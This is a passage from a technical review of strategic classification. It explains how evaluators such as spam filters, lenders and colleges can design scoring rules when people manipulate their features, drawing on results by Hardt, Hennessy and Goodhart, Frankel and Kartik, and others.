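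The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy of the published rule is within ε of the best that any published rule could achieve, as long as

2√(ln(n+1)/n) + √(ln(2/δ)/(8n)) ≤ ε/8

This condition does not depend on the number of features or the complexity of h, so the algorithm works even when h is too complicated for any efficient algorithm to learn from clean data. This is possible because gaming removes every distinction except the one c₁ makes, which also means that the best achievable accuracy may be low. The condition is also very conservative. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 it requires about 395,000 examples, although 100 were plenty on the 0–10 scale.

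A stronger version of the theorem covers an evaluator who uses the same records for several purposes, such as a school that first predicts academic success and later looks for basketball players. The number of examples needed then does depend on how varied the possible targets are.

### When costs are not separable

Agents often have several ways to manipulate and use the one with the lowest cost. If each way has a separable cost, the evaluator needs one threshold for each and accepts only reports that clear them all. The running time of Hardt and colleagues' extended algorithm grows as n^k, where n is the number of examples and k is the number of ways. With 1,000 examples, there are about a million combinations of thresholds to test for two ways and about a trillion for four. Any cost function on a finite population can be written as the minimum of separable costs, but this may require one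 for every pair of points.

The NP-hardness result covers cost functions that are metrics, such as straight-line distance. With a metric, moving between two points has the same cost in both directions, and a detour never costs less than the direct route. The result holds even if the evaluator knows every agent's correct label, so the difficulty is computational and more data would not help.

In the proof, any two points are either 1.5 or 2.5 apart, and agents can move only the shorter distance. Accepting a point therefore also admits agents from all its close neighbours, qualified or not. Hardt and colleagues arrange the points so that finding the best set to accept would solve 3SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all hold at once. This is a worst case, so an evaluator's actual problem may be easier. The theorem also concerns rules that get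 ever closer to the optimum as the population grows, and it doesn't exclude an efficient algorithm that always gets within, say, five percentage points of it.

A common way around NP-hardness is local search, which starts with some rule and changes the decision on one point at a time for as long as accuracy improves. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that even finding a rule that no single change would improve is PLS-hard, which means at least as hard as a large family of local search problems with no known efficient solution. This also holds for metric costs.

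### Curved boundaries

Most work on strategic classification uses linear rules, which accept everyone on one side of a straight line (or, with more features, a flat plane). Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, explain that these rules are convenient because, if cost is straight-line distance, everyone who moves goes in the same direction, at right angles to the line. Gaming then has the same effect as shifting the line by the maximum distance agents will move, and the evaluator can shift it back without losing any accuracy.

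With a curved boundary, agents move in different directions, and the evaluator may be unable to recover the lost accuracy. Suppose that on the 0–10 scale only agents between 5 and 6 are qualified, and that moving down costs as much as moving up. If the evaluator accepts only the value 5.5, everyone between 3.5 and 7.5 moves there, and 30% of the population passes wrongly. Accepting a different value doesn't help, so the best rule is to reject everyone. That rule is wrong for 10% of the population, whereas without gaming a rule could classify everyone correctly. Equal costs for all agents therefore don't guarantee that an evaluator can repair a pass–fail rule.

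In general, the region that passes after gaming can't be smaller than a ball whose radius is the agents' reach. Neural networks can approximate practically any boundary on clean data, but once agents respond, there are some boundaries that no model can produce. Curved rules may still be worth using. In simulations by Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld, the best possible accuracy fell as reach grew and as the two classes overlapped more, but with heavy overlap it was still well above the best linear rule's. In *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026) describe a method for training curved rules that accounts for the agents' response, and report higher accuracy under gaming on common datasets.

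### How many examples the evaluator needs

Even with unlimited computing time, an evaluator may not be able to learn a good rule from a limited number of examples. Without gaming, its ability to do so depends on the VC dimension of the set of rules it considers, which is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. A finite sample is enough to find a nearly best rule in the set if the VC dimension is finite, but no sample size is guaranteed to be enough if it is infinite.

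With gaming, learnability depends on the VC dimension of the rules as they work after agents respond. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld suspected that, for ordinary distance costs, a learnable set of rules would always remain learnable. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, including Rosenfeld, 2026) gives a counterexample on a single line where everyone can move the same distance.

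A simplified version has one rule for each subset of the numbers 1 to n. Each rule accepts a point just above each number in its subset, with a tiny offset that differs from rule to rule. No two rules accept the same point, so the VC dimension is 1. If agents can move by up to a third, the offsets no longer matter. An agent at 5⅓, for example, passes exactly when the rule's subset contains 5. The rules can then label n points in every possible way, and n can be arbitrarily large.

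Nobody would use such rules in practice. Filmus and colleagues also prove that learnability is preserved if both the rules and the possible moves can be written with arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms. That covers linear rules, decision trees, neural networks with common activation functions, and the usual distances. For most evaluators, then, losing attainable accuracy is a more serious worry than losing learnability.

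These results assume that the evaluator has unmanipulated examples. Hutton and colleagues study an evaluator who knows which changes are possible but sees applicants one at a time, after they have manipulated their features. Their algorithm sometimes announces that it will accept the next applicant whatever the features. That applicant has no reason to manipulate, so the evaluator gets an unmanipulated record at the risk of one bad acceptance. With 1,000 candidate rules, one of them perfect, and 10,000 applicants, the algorithm does this about 2.6% of the time. The expected number of mistakes then grows only with the square root of the number of applicants. The method could help any evaluator who has no data from before the score existed and can tolerate occasional unconditional acceptances.

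The conditions for learning change if agents can become qualified by changing their features. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) gives a set of rules that an evaluator can learn when agents only game but not when they improve.

### Experiments on spam

Brückner and Scheffer tested their model on four collections of real email, covering periods from three months to seven years. They trained each filter on 400 of the oldest messages and tested it on later ones in date order. Across all the test periods, the version with the levelling-off loss did significantly better than a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that ignores gaming, in 69 comparisons and worse in 6. In the three-month collection, most methods did about equally well, probably because the spam had little time to change.

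The spammers in this test were real, but they were responding to the filters of their day, not to Brückner and Scheffer's. The results show that preparing for manipulation helps a filter stay effective over time. They give less support to the Stackelberg assumption, because a model in which filter and sender move simultaneously did almost as well, with 14 wins to the Stackelberg model's 16. The advantage over ordinary classifiers also shrank as the training set grew.

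Hardt and colleagues used 7,076 short reviews, called tips, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for recommending places. Half were spam. They kept the 15 most informative of 60 features and set the manipulation costs by hand, according to how much revenue a spammer would lose:

| Change | Cost per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Removing URLs, phone numbers or email addresses | 1 |
| Gaining followers | 1 |
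| Adding words or capital letters | 0.1 |

They call the exact values "rather arbitrary". But the values matter a great deal, because with a linear separable cost the algorithm uses the costs as the weights of its rule and learns only the cutoff from the data. A tip scores lower for each URL and higher for each follower its author has, whether or not the labelled examples support those weights. The rule can work because some features that are hard for spammers to change also help identify spam.

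Hardt and colleagues simulated the gaming by calculating how each author would respond to the published rule, and compared their algorithm with a linear SVM. To make the test harder, they added random noise to the cost weights the algorithm used and left out of its assumed costs a squared-distance cost that the simulated authors faced. The algorithm was still more accurate than the SVM, even with a small amount of gaming. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) notes that the algorithm's accuracy also declined as gaming increased. Mixing the SVM's weights into the assumed costs often gave a better balance between accuracy and resistance to gaming.

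The experiment shows that the method tolerates moderate errors in the assumed costs, provided that agents respond roughly as the model predicts. It can't show whether they do, because no spammer on Apontador ever faced the rule, and the simulated authors knew the rule exactly and responded to it perfectly. Their true costs were also a distorted version of the ones Hardt and colleagues had chosen, so the experiment didn't test the method on spammers whose costs were entirely different.

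## Choosing the manipulation cost function

An evaluator who drops every feature that looks easy to fake has assumed a cost function in which manipulation is free for those features and impossible for the rest. Most real features lie in between, and for those the evaluator has to decide how the cost grows with the size of the change. With a single feature, this choice barely affects where to put a cutoff, but it changes how much manipulation damages a linear score and how to correct for it.

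### Four costs compared

This example again uses the scale from 0 to 10, where agents are qualified at 6 or above and passing is worth 2. The table compares four possible costs of raising a feature by a from its true value x. For the linear score, which has a slope of 1, costs are measured in points of prediction.

| Cost | Best cutoff | Average cost to agents who move to pass | Move under the linear score | Correction to the linear score |
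|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: a | 8 | 1.00 | none or unlimited | keep the slope below 1 |
| Squared: a²/2 | 8 | 0.67 | 1 | lower the intercept by 1 |
| Relative: 3a²/x | 8 | 0.62 | x/6 | lower the slope to 0.87 |
| Fixed: 1 for a step of exactly 2 | 8 | 1.00 | 2 | lower the intercept by 2 |

Under all four costs, an agent at exactly 6 can reach 8 and no further, so the best cutoff is the same. To place a cutoff on a single feature, the evaluator needs to know only how far that agent can move, as long as agents with higher true values can reach at least as high. To calculate the social burden as well, the evaluator needs the rest of the cost curve.

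If the marginal cost of manipulation is constant, a linear score leads to either no gaming or unlimited gaming, so Hennessy and Goodhart exclude this case by requiring γ to be greater than 1. An evaluator who faces a constant marginal cost can prevent gaming by keeping the score's slope below that cost, but this means reducing the slope if the one fitted to clean data is steeper.

### Costs with several features

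With several features, a linear cost can also cause problems for cutoffs. Hardt and colleagues describe reducing a feature as free, but their formula subtracts the value of the reduction from the cost of increasing other features. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, point out that this makes the outcome unstable. Suppose books and board games each cost £1, and a school's rule gives 1.1 points per book and 1 point per game. Replacing ten games with ten books costs nothing and adds a point. The formula doesn't limit these swaps, so every family passes. Only a rule whose weights are exactly proportional to the prices avoids this.

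If agents get no money back for reducing a feature, the problem disappears. Agents then raise only the feature that adds the most points per pound, and the evaluator can raise the cutoff by the number of points an agent could afford to buy.

Squared distance also avoids free swaps, but it is not separable. If a cost is separable, then for any two starting points and two destinations where all four moves have a positive cost, both ways of pairing starts with destinations have the same total cost. With starting points 0 and 1 and destinations 3 and 4, the totals are equal under a linear cost (3 + 3 = 4 + 2) but differ under squared distance (9 + 9 = 18 and 16 + 4 = 20).

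Hardt and colleagues' guarantee for separable costs therefore doesn't cover squared distance, but the evaluator isn't necessarily worse off. If the correct boundary between qualified and unqualified agents is a straight line, raising the cutoff restores full accuracy. Under squared distance, the school could also distinguish a family with 10 books and 60 games from one with 60 books and 10 games, as long as moving most of the way to the other's position would be too costly for either family. No rule can distinguish them under the linear separable cost.

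Hennessy and Goodhart write that Hardt and colleagues consider only separable costs, and Gamba and Hennessy repeat this description. The description fits the main algorithm but omits the extension to the minimum of several separable costs and the hardness result for metric costs.

The extension can also approximate ordinary distances. Hardt and colleagues choose a set of reference points so that every possible report is within a small distance ε of at least one. The lowest-cost route through two reference points then costs at most 4ε more than the direct move, and each route has a separable cost. But ten reference points give 100 routes, which is far too many for the algorithm.

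### A lending model with two kinds of cost

The effect of a cost function also depends on how much agents gain from each extra point. Gamba and Hennessy's 2024 working paper on credit risk examines two costs in a setting where that gain varies. A lender makes loans of 1 and recovers a share l if the borrower defaults. It sets the interest rate ρ at which it expects to earn the risk-free rate r, given the predicted probability of repayment p:

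ρ = l + (1 + r − l)/p − 1

In the simulations, r is 0 and l is 0.5. Raising the predicted probability of repayment from 50% to 60% cuts the interest rate from 50% to 33%, while raising it from 80% to 90% cuts the rate only from 12.5% to 5.6%. Risky borrowers therefore gain most from gaming.

The true probability of repayment is F(a + bx), where x is a feature such as a financial ratio and F is a straight line, a logistic curve or a normal curve. Borrowers can inflate x in one of two ways:

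- **Fixed-size manipulation:** a borrower either adds a set amount δ or does nothing. The cost is random, and only the borrower knows it.
- **Quadratic manipulation:** a borrower can add any amount m, at a cost of cm²/2.

#### Refitting after gaming

Suppose the lender posts the clean intercept a and slope b, waits for borrowers to respond, and refits the model to their reports. Unless b is zero, at least one coefficient falls, and the manipulation cost function determines whether it is the intercept, the slope, or both.

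With quadratic costs, the intercept falls and the slope rises. In the linear simulation with the steepest clean slope, the riskiest borrower adds about 0.36 to x and the safest adds about 0.13. True values span 1.8 units, but reported values span only about 1.57. The same differences in repayment are spread over this narrower range, so the fitted slope is about 15% steeper. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, quadratic absolute costs leave the slope unchanged. The slope rises here because the lender's pricing gives risky borrowers more reason to manipulate.

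Fixed-size manipulation has two opposing effects on the slope. Risky borrowers are still more likely to manipulate, which steepens it. But some borrowers manipulate while others with the same true x do not, and this noise flattens it. In the linear simulations, the refitted slope is sometimes below and sometimes above the clean slope.

In these simulations, refitting removes nearly all the error that gaming adds. With fixed-size manipulation and the steepest linear slope, almost everyone manipulates, and the clean model overstates their chance of repayment by five percentage points, which adds about 0.0025 to the mean squared error. After refitting, gaming adds at most about 0.00004, whatever the slope. This remaining error rises and then falls as the clean slope gets steeper, because the noise disappears once nearly everyone manipulates. With quadratic costs, it keeps rising.

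The manipulation cost function also affects how many refits it takes to approach a fixed-point rule, meaning one that is optimal for the manipulated data it produces. The first refit comes close when manipulation has a fixed size, but is still far off when costs are quadratic and the clean slope is steep.

#### When everyone manipulates

Suppose a = 0, b = 1 and F is logistic, with true features between 0 and 1. Manipulation adds 0.2 to a borrower's feature and costs at most 3 percentage points of interest. Under the clean model, manipulation cuts the riskiest borrower's rate from 50% to 40.9% and the safest borrower's from 18.4% to 15.1%. Even the safest borrower saves 3.3 points, which is more than the maximum cost, so everyone manipulates.

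The lender refits and gets an intercept of −0.2 and a slope of 1. The safest borrower would now pay 22.5% without manipulating and pays 18.4% with it, which is the correct rate for the true feature. The saving has grown to 4.1 points, so everyone continues to manipulate. In general, an intercept of a − bδ restores full predictive power, because

a − bδ + b(x + δ) = a + bx

As in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, the predictions are right and the borrowers' spending on manipulation is wasted.

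#### Why a steeper slope can help

If only some borrowers manipulate under the clean slope, a lender who can commit to a rule can make them behave more alike by flattening the slope so that few manipulate, or by steepening it so that nearly all do. Gamba and Hennessy find that flattening works better when the clean slope is low and steepening works better when it is high.

Suppose the clean slope is 0.3, borrowers' manipulation costs are spread evenly between 0 and 3.35 points of interest, and everything else is as before. The lender sets the intercept so that credit scores are right on average. About 79% of borrowers manipulate if the posted slope is 0.3, and about 93% do if it is 0.36. The steeper slope slightly exaggerates the differences between borrowers, but it removes more noise than it adds error, so the mean squared error of the credit score falls from about 0.00060 to 0.00046. Both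 errors are tiny, so the example is more useful for showing which way to adjust the slope than for the accuracy gained.

Frankel and Kartik recommend the opposite in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019). In their model, an evaluator who can commit to a rule should make it less sensitive to manipulable data than the fixed-point rule. Their agents face quadratic costs and manipulate by different amounts, so a steeper slope widens those differences. If manipulation instead has a fixed size δ, a steeper slope cannot increase it once everyone has added δ.

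With quadratic costs, Gamba and Hennessy find that a committed lender's rule is almost identical to the fixed-point rule. A Northern Finance Association conference abstract, apparently for another version of their paper, covers only quadratic costs and allows borrowers to differ in their sensitivity to interest rates. There the committed lender discourages manipulation by slightly lowering the slope and raising the intercept. Repeated refitting also reaches a fixed point if manipulation costs are high enough. The argument for a steeper slope therefore depends on manipulation being all-or-nothing, and an evaluator should have good evidence of that before using one.

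### The price of a wrong cost function

A wrong cost function does limited harm to a linear score with one feature if it gets the typical size of the manipulation roughly right. Suppose true values are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the true cost in the first table is relative, but the evaluator assumes a squared cost and lowers the intercept by 1. Gaming then adds 0.26 to the mean squared error, compared with 0.93 without correction. If the evaluator uses the relative correction when the true cost is squared, gaming adds 0.15, compared with 1 without correction.

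Levanon and Rosenfeld found much larger losses in simulations of pass–fail rules with many features. They reused Hardt and colleagues' Brazilian spam data, on which guessing is right 50% of the time. Each simulated author's cost combined a linear cost with squared distance.

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no gaming | 81% |
| Ordinary training, authors game | about 54% |
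| Hardt and colleagues' algorithm, which assumes a linear cost | about 69% when the squared part is tiny, falling quickly to 50% as it grows |
| Training with the correct mixture | about 80% once the squared part has a weight of at least 0.2 |

The last row uses Levanon and Rosenfeld's own method, which improves a classifier in many small steps and simulates the agents' response at each one. Agents' behaviour changes abruptly when passing becomes worth the cost, so the method replaces the jump with a smooth curve to calculate which way to adjust the classifier. It works with any convex cost, including squared distance. On three other datasets, covering credit default, card fraud and companies in financial distress, its accuracy was also close to that of ordinary training without gaming.

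The 80% is a best case, because the method used the same cost formula as the simulated authors. In one of Levanon and Rosenfeld's tests on artificial data, the evaluator thought manipulation cost four times as much as it did. Since the cost was quadratic, agents could move twice as far as the evaluator expected. Accuracy was 74%, compared with nearly 100% for an evaluator who knew the true cost. Training for the worst case over a wide range of possible costs raised accuracy to 91%.

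In the other test, two features lay on a curve, so agents could not change one without changing the other. An evaluator who assumed that agents could change the first feature freely achieved 52% accuracy, while one who ignored gaming achieved 89%. The first evaluator had put all the weight on the first feature to prepare for moves that agents could not make. A method that estimated the curve from the data and confined agents' moves to it reached 98%. Before relying on a correction, an evaluator should therefore compare it with the uncorrected rule under several plausible cost functions.

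### Costs that change with the rule

All these calculations take the manipulation cost as given, but an evaluator can sometimes change it. Levanon and Rosenfeld give the example of a bank that counts applicants' credit cards and also issues cards. Its fees and eligibility rules affect how easily people can change the count. In a simulation where the evaluator could adjust costs as well as the rule, accuracy rose from 72% to 97%.

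An evaluator can also change costs without intending to. When US colleges made admissions tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic, demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) models a university that admits applicants in two successive years. The university knows this year's manipulation costs, but next year's could fall anywhere in a range that depends on the weights in this year's admission rule. It chooses this year's rule to minimise this year's loss plus next year's loss under the worst costs in that range, and it chooses next year's rule after seeing the actual costs.

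Alhanouti and colleagues simulated applicants using real distributions of SAT scores and extracurricular activities, and compared this university with one that plans a year at a time. The figures are averages per 100 applicants in each year:

| | Plans ahead | Plans one year at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions, first year | 26.8 | 25.9 |
| Wrong decisions, second year | 7.4 | 23.7 |
| Manipulations by unqualified applicants, both years | 15.7 | 41.1 |
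| Manipulations by qualified applicants, both years | 23.7 | 11.0 |

Planning ahead makes the university's decisions slightly less accurate in the first year but much more accurate in the second. It also more than doubles the number of qualified applicants who manipulate, nearly all of whom do so in the first year.

The size of the gain depends on assumptions that may not hold elsewhere. In the simulation, a heavier weight on a feature allows the cost of manipulating it to fall the next year, but in the test-preparation market, prices fell when colleges gave tests less weight. The model also ties next year's costs to the absolute size of the weights. Halving every weight would not change this year's decisions, because the university admits anyone whose weighted total is above zero, but in the model it would limit how far manipulation costs could fall. Real applicants would have no reason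 to respond to such a change. To plan ahead, an evaluator first needs evidence of which way costs move, perhaps from what coaches and agencies charged before and after an earlier rule change.

### Matching costs to features

A linear cost suits things that agents can buy at a market price, such as books, advertising or social media followers. It works well for a cutoff. Before using it with a linear score, the evaluator should identify what stops agents from buying without limit, such as a budget, a price that rises with demand or a growing risk of detection, and include it in the cost function. With several features, the evaluator should also check whether agents can recover money by reducing one of them, since few people can sell a qualification the way a family can sell its board games.

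An absolute cost with γ above 1 is the natural choice when each further change is harder than the last and a change of a given size is equally hard for everyone, wherever they start. Coaching for a test may fit, since a student's free time runs out at about the same rate whatever the starting score.

Relative costs suit financial statements and other quantities that vary widely in size between agents, such as a company's customer numbers or a charity's donations. They are likely to fit if exaggerating by the same amount would look more suspicious coming from a small organisation than from a large one. The formula doesn't work for agents whose true value is zero, so the evaluator has to treat them separately.

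Some manipulations are all-or-nothing, such as hiring an application coach or moving a debt off the balance sheet. A fixed cost is more realistic for these, and the main quantity to estimate is the share of agents who would act. Manipulation adds little noise when that share is near 0% or 100% and the most when it is near 50%, and a correction can't remove this noise.

One score can use features with different types of manipulation cost. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, costs add up across features, so the evaluator can lower the intercept for features with absolute costs and adjust the slopes of those with relative costs.

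Data collected after the score came into use can help check the choice of cost function. If the population's true features have stayed about the same, then under a linear score, absolute costs shift the whole distribution of reports and relative costs stretch it. Fixed-size manipulation moves some reports by one step and leaves the rest unchanged. Under a cutoff, linear, squared and relative costs produce a gap below the pass mark and a spike at it. A fixed step also produces a gap, but no spike, because agents overshoot the pass mark by different amounts.

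## Allowing for agents who differ in gaming ability

In their basic form, both models assume that every agent has the same cost function and that the evaluator knows it. Because everyone then responds in the same way, the evaluator can work back from a report to the true value, or at least to whether the agent was qualified. This is why it could undo manipulation completely in many of the earlier examples. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, argue that this assumption takes the "sting" out of Goodhart's law, because much of the difficulty in well-known examples of the law came from not knowing how people would respond.

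Real agents differ in gaming ability. For example, only some families can pay for test coaching, and only some online sellers are willing to buy fake reviews. The evaluator then can't tell whether a high score reflects a high true value or skill at gaming, as with the two households that each reported 120 books.

### A cutoff that no adjustment can repair

In the earlier example, the population is spread evenly between 0 and 10, agents are qualified at 6 or above, and passing is worth 2. Suppose half the agents can raise x at a cost of 1 per unit, which gives them a reach of 2, and the other half cannot raise it at all.

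With a cutoff at 6, the movers with true values between 4 and 6 pass wrongly. They make up 10% of the population. A cutoff at 8 keeps them out, but it also rejects the qualified agents between 6 and 8 who cannot move, who make up another 10%. In between, each error that the evaluator prevents costs it one of the opposite kind:

| Cutoff | Wrongly accepted (all movers) | Wrongly rejected (all non-movers) | Total errors |
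|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 7 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 8 | 0% | 10% | 10% |

Cutoffs below 6 or above 8 do worse. More complicated rules, such as accepting some ranges of reports and rejecting others, can't get below 10% either.

The lowest possible error is 20% of the smaller group's share of the population, whether that group is the agents who can move or those who can't. The best cutoff is 6 if 10% of agents can move and 8 if 90% can, and the error is 2% in both cases. The error disappears when everyone can move, just as Gamba and Hennessy's lender could restore full accuracy when every borrower manipulated.

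An evaluator can do better by deciding some cases by lottery. Suppose it accepts every report of 8 or more, and accepts a report y between 6 and 8 with a probability just under (y − 6)/2. Qualified movers then go to 8, because certain acceptance is worth slightly more to them than the cost of reaching it. Unqualified movers stay where they are, because reaching 8 costs them more than 2 and a lower report gives too small a chance of acceptance to be worth its cost. Only the non-movers between 6 and 8 face the lottery, and on average half of them are rejected. The error falls from 10% to 5%.

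In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik mention a more general argument by Braverman and Garg that random decisions can improve accuracy and reduce manipulation costs. But randomizing gives equally qualified people different decisions by chance, and the evaluator has to know the manipulation costs to set the probabilities.

### Groups with unequal costs

Gaming ability often differs between social groups. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) models an advantaged group with lower manipulation costs and a disadvantaged group with higher ones. Its main example is the SAT, a US college admissions test for which richer families can buy coaching. The evaluator knows both groups' costs but has to apply one rule to everyone, since it can rarely set separate standards by group, especially for legally protected groups. With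 separate standards, the evaluator in the example above would make no errors, using a cutoff of 8 for movers and 6 for everyone else.

Hu and colleagues prove that any sensible cutoff lies between the one that classifies the disadvantaged group perfectly and the higher one that classifies the advantaged group perfectly. Every cutoff in this range accepts some unqualified members of the advantaged group, rejects some qualified members of the disadvantaged group, or does both. No cutoff in the range rejects qualified members of the advantaged group or accepts unqualified members of the disadvantaged group. This holds however the evaluator weighs the two kinds of error, and also for linear rules on several features if costs are linear. The result assumes that any true value that qualifies someone in the advantaged group would also qualify someone in the disadvantaged group.

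The constant 10% in the table is a special case. Hu and colleagues consider two groups of equal size whose true values are evenly spread, where one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's and both kinds of error count equally. If an extra unit costs the same everywhere on the scale, all cutoffs in the range are equally good. If the cost of an extra unit rises along the scale, the highest cutoff in the range is best, because the amounts by which the two groups can raise their scores differ less there. If the cost falls along the scale, the lowest cutoff is best.

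Paying part of the disadvantaged group's costs, an obvious remedy, can leave both groups worse off. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the best cutoff without a subsidy is 0.398. At that cutoff, the evaluator classifies the disadvantaged group perfectly, but 6.4% of all applicants are members of the advantaged group whom it wrongly accepts. With a subsidy available, the evaluator does best by paying 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs and raising the cutoff to 0.546. Errors fall to 2.4% of applicants, but the evaluator now makes them by rejecting qualified members of the disadvantaged group.

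No applicant gains from this change. People who manipulate spend more to reach the higher cutoff, even after the subsidy. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in two further examples with linear costs, so it isn't limited to one set of numbers. An evaluator who wants the subsidy to help its recipients can avoid the problem by classifying people as before.

An evaluator can try to protect the group that its rule serves worst, rather than minimise total errors. In *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification*, Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian (2024) look for the rule that minimises the highest group error rate. In the table above, a cutoff at 6 misclassifies 20% of movers and no non-movers, and a cutoff at 8 misclassifies 20% of non-movers and no movers. A cutoff at 7 misclassifies 10% of each group, so it is the best choice by this standard, even though all three have the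 same total accuracy.

Diana and colleagues extend Hardt and colleagues' algorithm to several groups, each with its own separable cost function. One threshold per group determines whom a rule accepts, so the algorithm searches over combinations of thresholds, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of groups. For other cost functions, they reduce the problem to a series of ordinary strategic classification problems without fairness requirements. The length of this series grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but each problem can be hard to solve. In tests on real data with simulated gaming, even a simple version that shifted an ordinary linear boundary did better for the worst-served group than training that ignored gaming.

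The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) describes research in which a rule meant to equalise outcomes between groups, but designed without accounting for gaming, became less fair than an ordinary accuracy-focused rule once agents manipulated their features.

### A linear score with unequal agents

Frankel and Kartik's model applies the same idea to a linear score. Each agent has a true value x and a gaming ability u, and pays a²/(2u) to raise its report by a. This is Hennessy and Goodhart's quadratic absolute cost with c = 1/u, except that c now differs between agents. An agent who faces a slope of β therefore adds βu:

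x̃ = x + βu

Gaming ability can also stand for motivation, because an agent who values each point twice as much behaves exactly like one with half the costs.

Suppose the evaluator wants to predict x itself, so the slope on clean data is 1. Let x and u be uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. The score is then

β₀ + βx̃ = β₀ + βx + β²u

The evaluator can choose the intercept β₀ so that predictions are right on average. Each agent's prediction then differs from x for two reasons. The score gives true differences a weight of β instead of 1, and it also includes differences in gaming ability, with a weight of β². Because x and u are uncorrelated, the mean squared error that gaming adds is the sum of the two parts:

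(1 − β)² + β⁴

Hennessy and Goodhart's manipulation-proof condition requires the prediction to equal x for every agent. This is impossible when u differs across agents, because β would have to be 1 and β² would have to be 0. If u were the same for everyone, β²u would be a constant and the intercept could absorb it, as in their model.

#### Fixed-point and committed slopes

A naive evaluator posts a slope of 1, which gives an added error of 0 + 1 = 1. An evaluator who ignores the reports and predicts the average for everyone has a slope of 0 and an error of 1 + 0 = 1, so in this case the naive score is no more accurate than predicting the average.

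An evaluator who keeps refitting does much better. When agents respond to a slope of β, the reports have a variance of 1 + β² and a covariance of 1 with x, so a regression of x on the reports gives a slope of 1/(1 + β²). Refitting stops changing the rule when this equals β:

β³ + β = 1, so β ≈ 0.682

The added error at this fixed point is 0.318² + 0.682⁴ ≈ 0.318.

An evaluator who can commit to a slope chooses the one that minimises (1 − β)² + β⁴. Setting the derivative to zero gives

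2β³ + β = 1, so β ≈ 0.590

The added error is 0.410² + 0.590⁴ ≈ 0.289. Frankel and Kartik use this case to illustrate their advice to set the slope below the fixed point. They prove that doing so is best for any linear score in their model when the fixed-point slope is positive.

To explain the result, they separate information loss from the error that arises when the evaluator uses the reports less well than it could.

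| Rule | Slope | Information loss | Error from poor use of the reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Fixed point | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| Committed | 0.590 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| Ignore the reports | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At the fixed point, the slope is the best fit to the reports, so lowering it slightly does almost no harm. Lowering it also reduces manipulation, which makes the reports more informative, and this benefit is proportional to the cut. A small cut therefore always helps. In the last row, the slope is zero, so nobody has a reason to change their report. The reports then reveal x perfectly, but the evaluator gains nothing from them because it doesn't use them.

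Refitting may pass close to the best slope without stopping there. Starting from 1, it gives slopes of 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and eventually settles at 0.682. The slope of 0.61 has an added error of about 0.291, almost as low as the committed rule's. But an evaluator who judges each model by its fit to the latest data would replace it.

The committed rule is also hard to stick to. Once agents have responded to a slope of 0.59, a regression on their reports gives 0.74, and the evaluator must resist switching to it. Competition makes this harder. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that deliberately underuses credit data puts itself at a disadvantage to banks that don't, as does a college that underuses test scores. They therefore treat the fixed point as a prediction of what a competitive market will do, and suggest that regulation could make decisions more accurate. A dominant search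 engine or online marketplace can commit more easily, because its own rule determines how much people manipulate.

Hennessy and Goodhart suggest that their general algorithm could handle agents with different costs. In this example, it would find the committed slope, provided the evaluator knows how gaming ability varies and randomly assigns each agent in the clean data a value of u. Unlike ordinary refitting, the algorithm accounts for how a lower slope makes reports more informative.

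#### How far to lower the slope

When agents differ in gaming ability, the evaluator needs to lower both the intercept and the slope. The lower intercept corrects for the average ability, and the lower slope limits the noise from differences between agents.

If x and u are uncorrelated, the right slope depends on how widely gaming ability varies compared with true values. Doubling the standard deviation of u in the example lowers the fixed-point slope to 0.5 and the committed slope to about 0.42, and raises their added errors to 0.50 and 0.46. The committed slope is always at least about 79% of the fixed-point slope, however widely gaming ability varies. An evaluator who cannot estimate the variation precisely could therefore start from the fixed-point slope and reduce it by somewhat less than a fifth.

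When a score uses several features, Frankel and Kartik expect the evaluator to lower the weight most on those that are easiest to manipulate. For instance, if the length of someone's credit history is harder to manipulate than the share of their credit limit they use, a credit score should rely relatively more on the length of the history.

The calculation changes if gaming ability is correlated with true values. A positive correlation reduces the error under the committed rule. It is likely in school admissions, where richer families can afford both better schooling and more test coaching. A negative correlation is plausible where sellers who cut corners on quality also buy fake reviews. Poor sellers then inflate their ratings most, which narrows the gap between good and bad sellers, and the evaluator may need a slope above 1 to restore it.

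Commitment is most valuable when this negative correlation is very strong. Suppose gaming ability u falls by one unit for every extra unit of true value, and each agent adds a quarter of βu to their report. At a slope of β = 2, an extra unit of true value raises the report by half a unit and the prediction by one unit, so every prediction is correct. At β = 4, manipulation cancels the differences in true value, and everyone sends the same report. Frankel and Kartik show that in some cases very close to this one, the committed rule is almost perfect, while the only fixed point is hardly better than ignoring the reports.

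The advice to lower the slope can reverse if gaming ability is part of what the evaluator wants to predict. A student who is good at preparing for an admissions test, for example, may also be good at preparing for university exams. In the uncorrelated example, the committed slope is steeper than the fixed-point slope if gaming ability has a weight of more than about 38% in the predicted quantity.

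### When the evaluator does not know the costs

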